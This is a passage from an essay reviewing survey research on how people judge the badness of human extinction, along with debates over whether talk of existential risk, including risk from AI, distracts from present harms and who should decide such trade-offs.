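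They chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. With eight billion people alive, this also raises deaths in the last step from 80 million to 1.6 billion. Both changes should make people more likely to choose the last step, yet only 23% of the British participants did.

Other participants saw one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. The fourth described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless everyone died. The table shows the share who thought the last step was greater, meaning that extinction was uniquely bad.

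| Who answered | Basic version | Zebras | Sterility | Reminder | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 people in Britain | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 people in the US | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| 71 people whose main cause is existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterility results fit this explanation, although the American sterility result could be due to chance. The reminder result is harder to interpret, because participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

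The high figures in the last column depend on participants being told that the future will be wonderful. In a separate American sample of 183 people, the average participant expected it to be only slightly better than the present. The same people were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. The good future in the experiment also did not include galaxies full of people or digital minds. The results therefore suggest that many people would see the loss of a long and happy future as a special tragedy, but not that they share the total view or care how many people that future contains.

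Coleman, Caviola and colleagues extended this work to China in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). About 70% of participants in both countries said extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The reasons Americans rated most highly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. These are closer to Parfit's second kind of reason, and to Ord's, than to adding up happy lives.

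Whether people want to put preventing extinction first depends on how researchers ask. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

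By Bostrom's reasoning, a far smaller chance would be enough. Coleman and colleagues gave people a 10-to-15-minute lesson on calculating expected value, with practice questions. It changed neither the chance of human extinction they required nor their priorities. In another experiment, people first considered a threat to a city of one million. This lowered the chance they required from 20% to 9.5%, but again left their priorities unchanged.

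Perhaps these people reject expected value as a way to set priorities, or perhaps they didn't know how to apply a short lesson to such an unfamiliar subject. Their priorities also weren't very consistent, since the average participant slightly favoured preventing extinction over five everyday issues in one experiment and the everyday issues in the other. The Chinese sample was small, at 143 people from an online panel, and two countries aren't representative of humanity.

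All these questions were about extinction, so they don't show how many people would call a happy civilisation without advanced technology a catastrophe. The term is also confusing. Torres noted in IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* in 2015 that a Cambridge research centre defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction. So someone who supports work on existential risk because they want humanity to survive might be surprised to learn that permanent technological stagnation counts too.

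### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Crary objects that Ord and MacAskill make climate change seem less urgent because it probably won't kill everyone. It is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and Indigenous and racialised groups suffer most. Some philosophers inside the field have seen a similar problem. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes Mogensen's observation that, for utilitarians, improving the long-term future seems to trump "any obligation to help people who are currently badly off".

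This is a fair criticism of anyone who sets priorities by existential risk alone. But people can think that climate change is unlikely to end humanity and still want to stop it because it harms people now. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to estimate how much climate change adds to the total chance of extinction, rather than ask whether it is an existential risk. That estimate would include the risk it adds by making societies more vulnerable to other disasters.

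Critics make the same complaint about AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk makes readers less concerned about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five news items about existential risk from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

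Reading the items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment showed no such effect.

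Reading five headlines is very different from following the news for years, and the critics worry about governments and funders as well as readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument but leave open how talk of existential risk affects funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says a stronger version would need to show that such talk increases hype and investment, or gives AI companies more control over public debate, and that this then draws effort away from present harms. The paper questions each step, noting that companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

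People campaigning about AI may have a practical reason to talk about present harms anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They find that concern rises more when messages mention jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Who should decide?

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate several subjects that are now treated as one. Scientists could study how likely extinction and global catastrophes are without first agreeing on what makes a future good. Philosophers could separately debate whether extinction would be bad and what kinds of society are worth having. As a first step, they could list dystopias that nearly every moral view rejects, which should be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential.

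Dividing the academic work in this way would make estimates easier to compare, but a government would still have to decide, for example, whether to accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in return for more freedom. Cremer and Kemp would put such choices to ordinary citizens, through surveys and assemblies whose members hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. They expect voters to reject any plan to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future. They also cite research suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a uniform group of individually more capable people.

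That research is most relevant to questions whose answer people can recognise once someone finds it, such as which safety measure works. It is less clear that a diverse group would better judge whether the loss of people who never exist matters. Surveys can't settle this either. They can show what people believe, and whether a reminder or a different question changes their answers, but a majority can be wrong about what is valuable, as majorities have been about slavery.

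Public opinion matters more directly to the question of who may impose risks on whom. Even if the total view is correct, it doesn't follow that its supporters may gamble with everyone else's lives, or put everyone under surveillance to protect a future that most people never chose. A vote would give living people a say, but not the future people whose existence may depend on the result.
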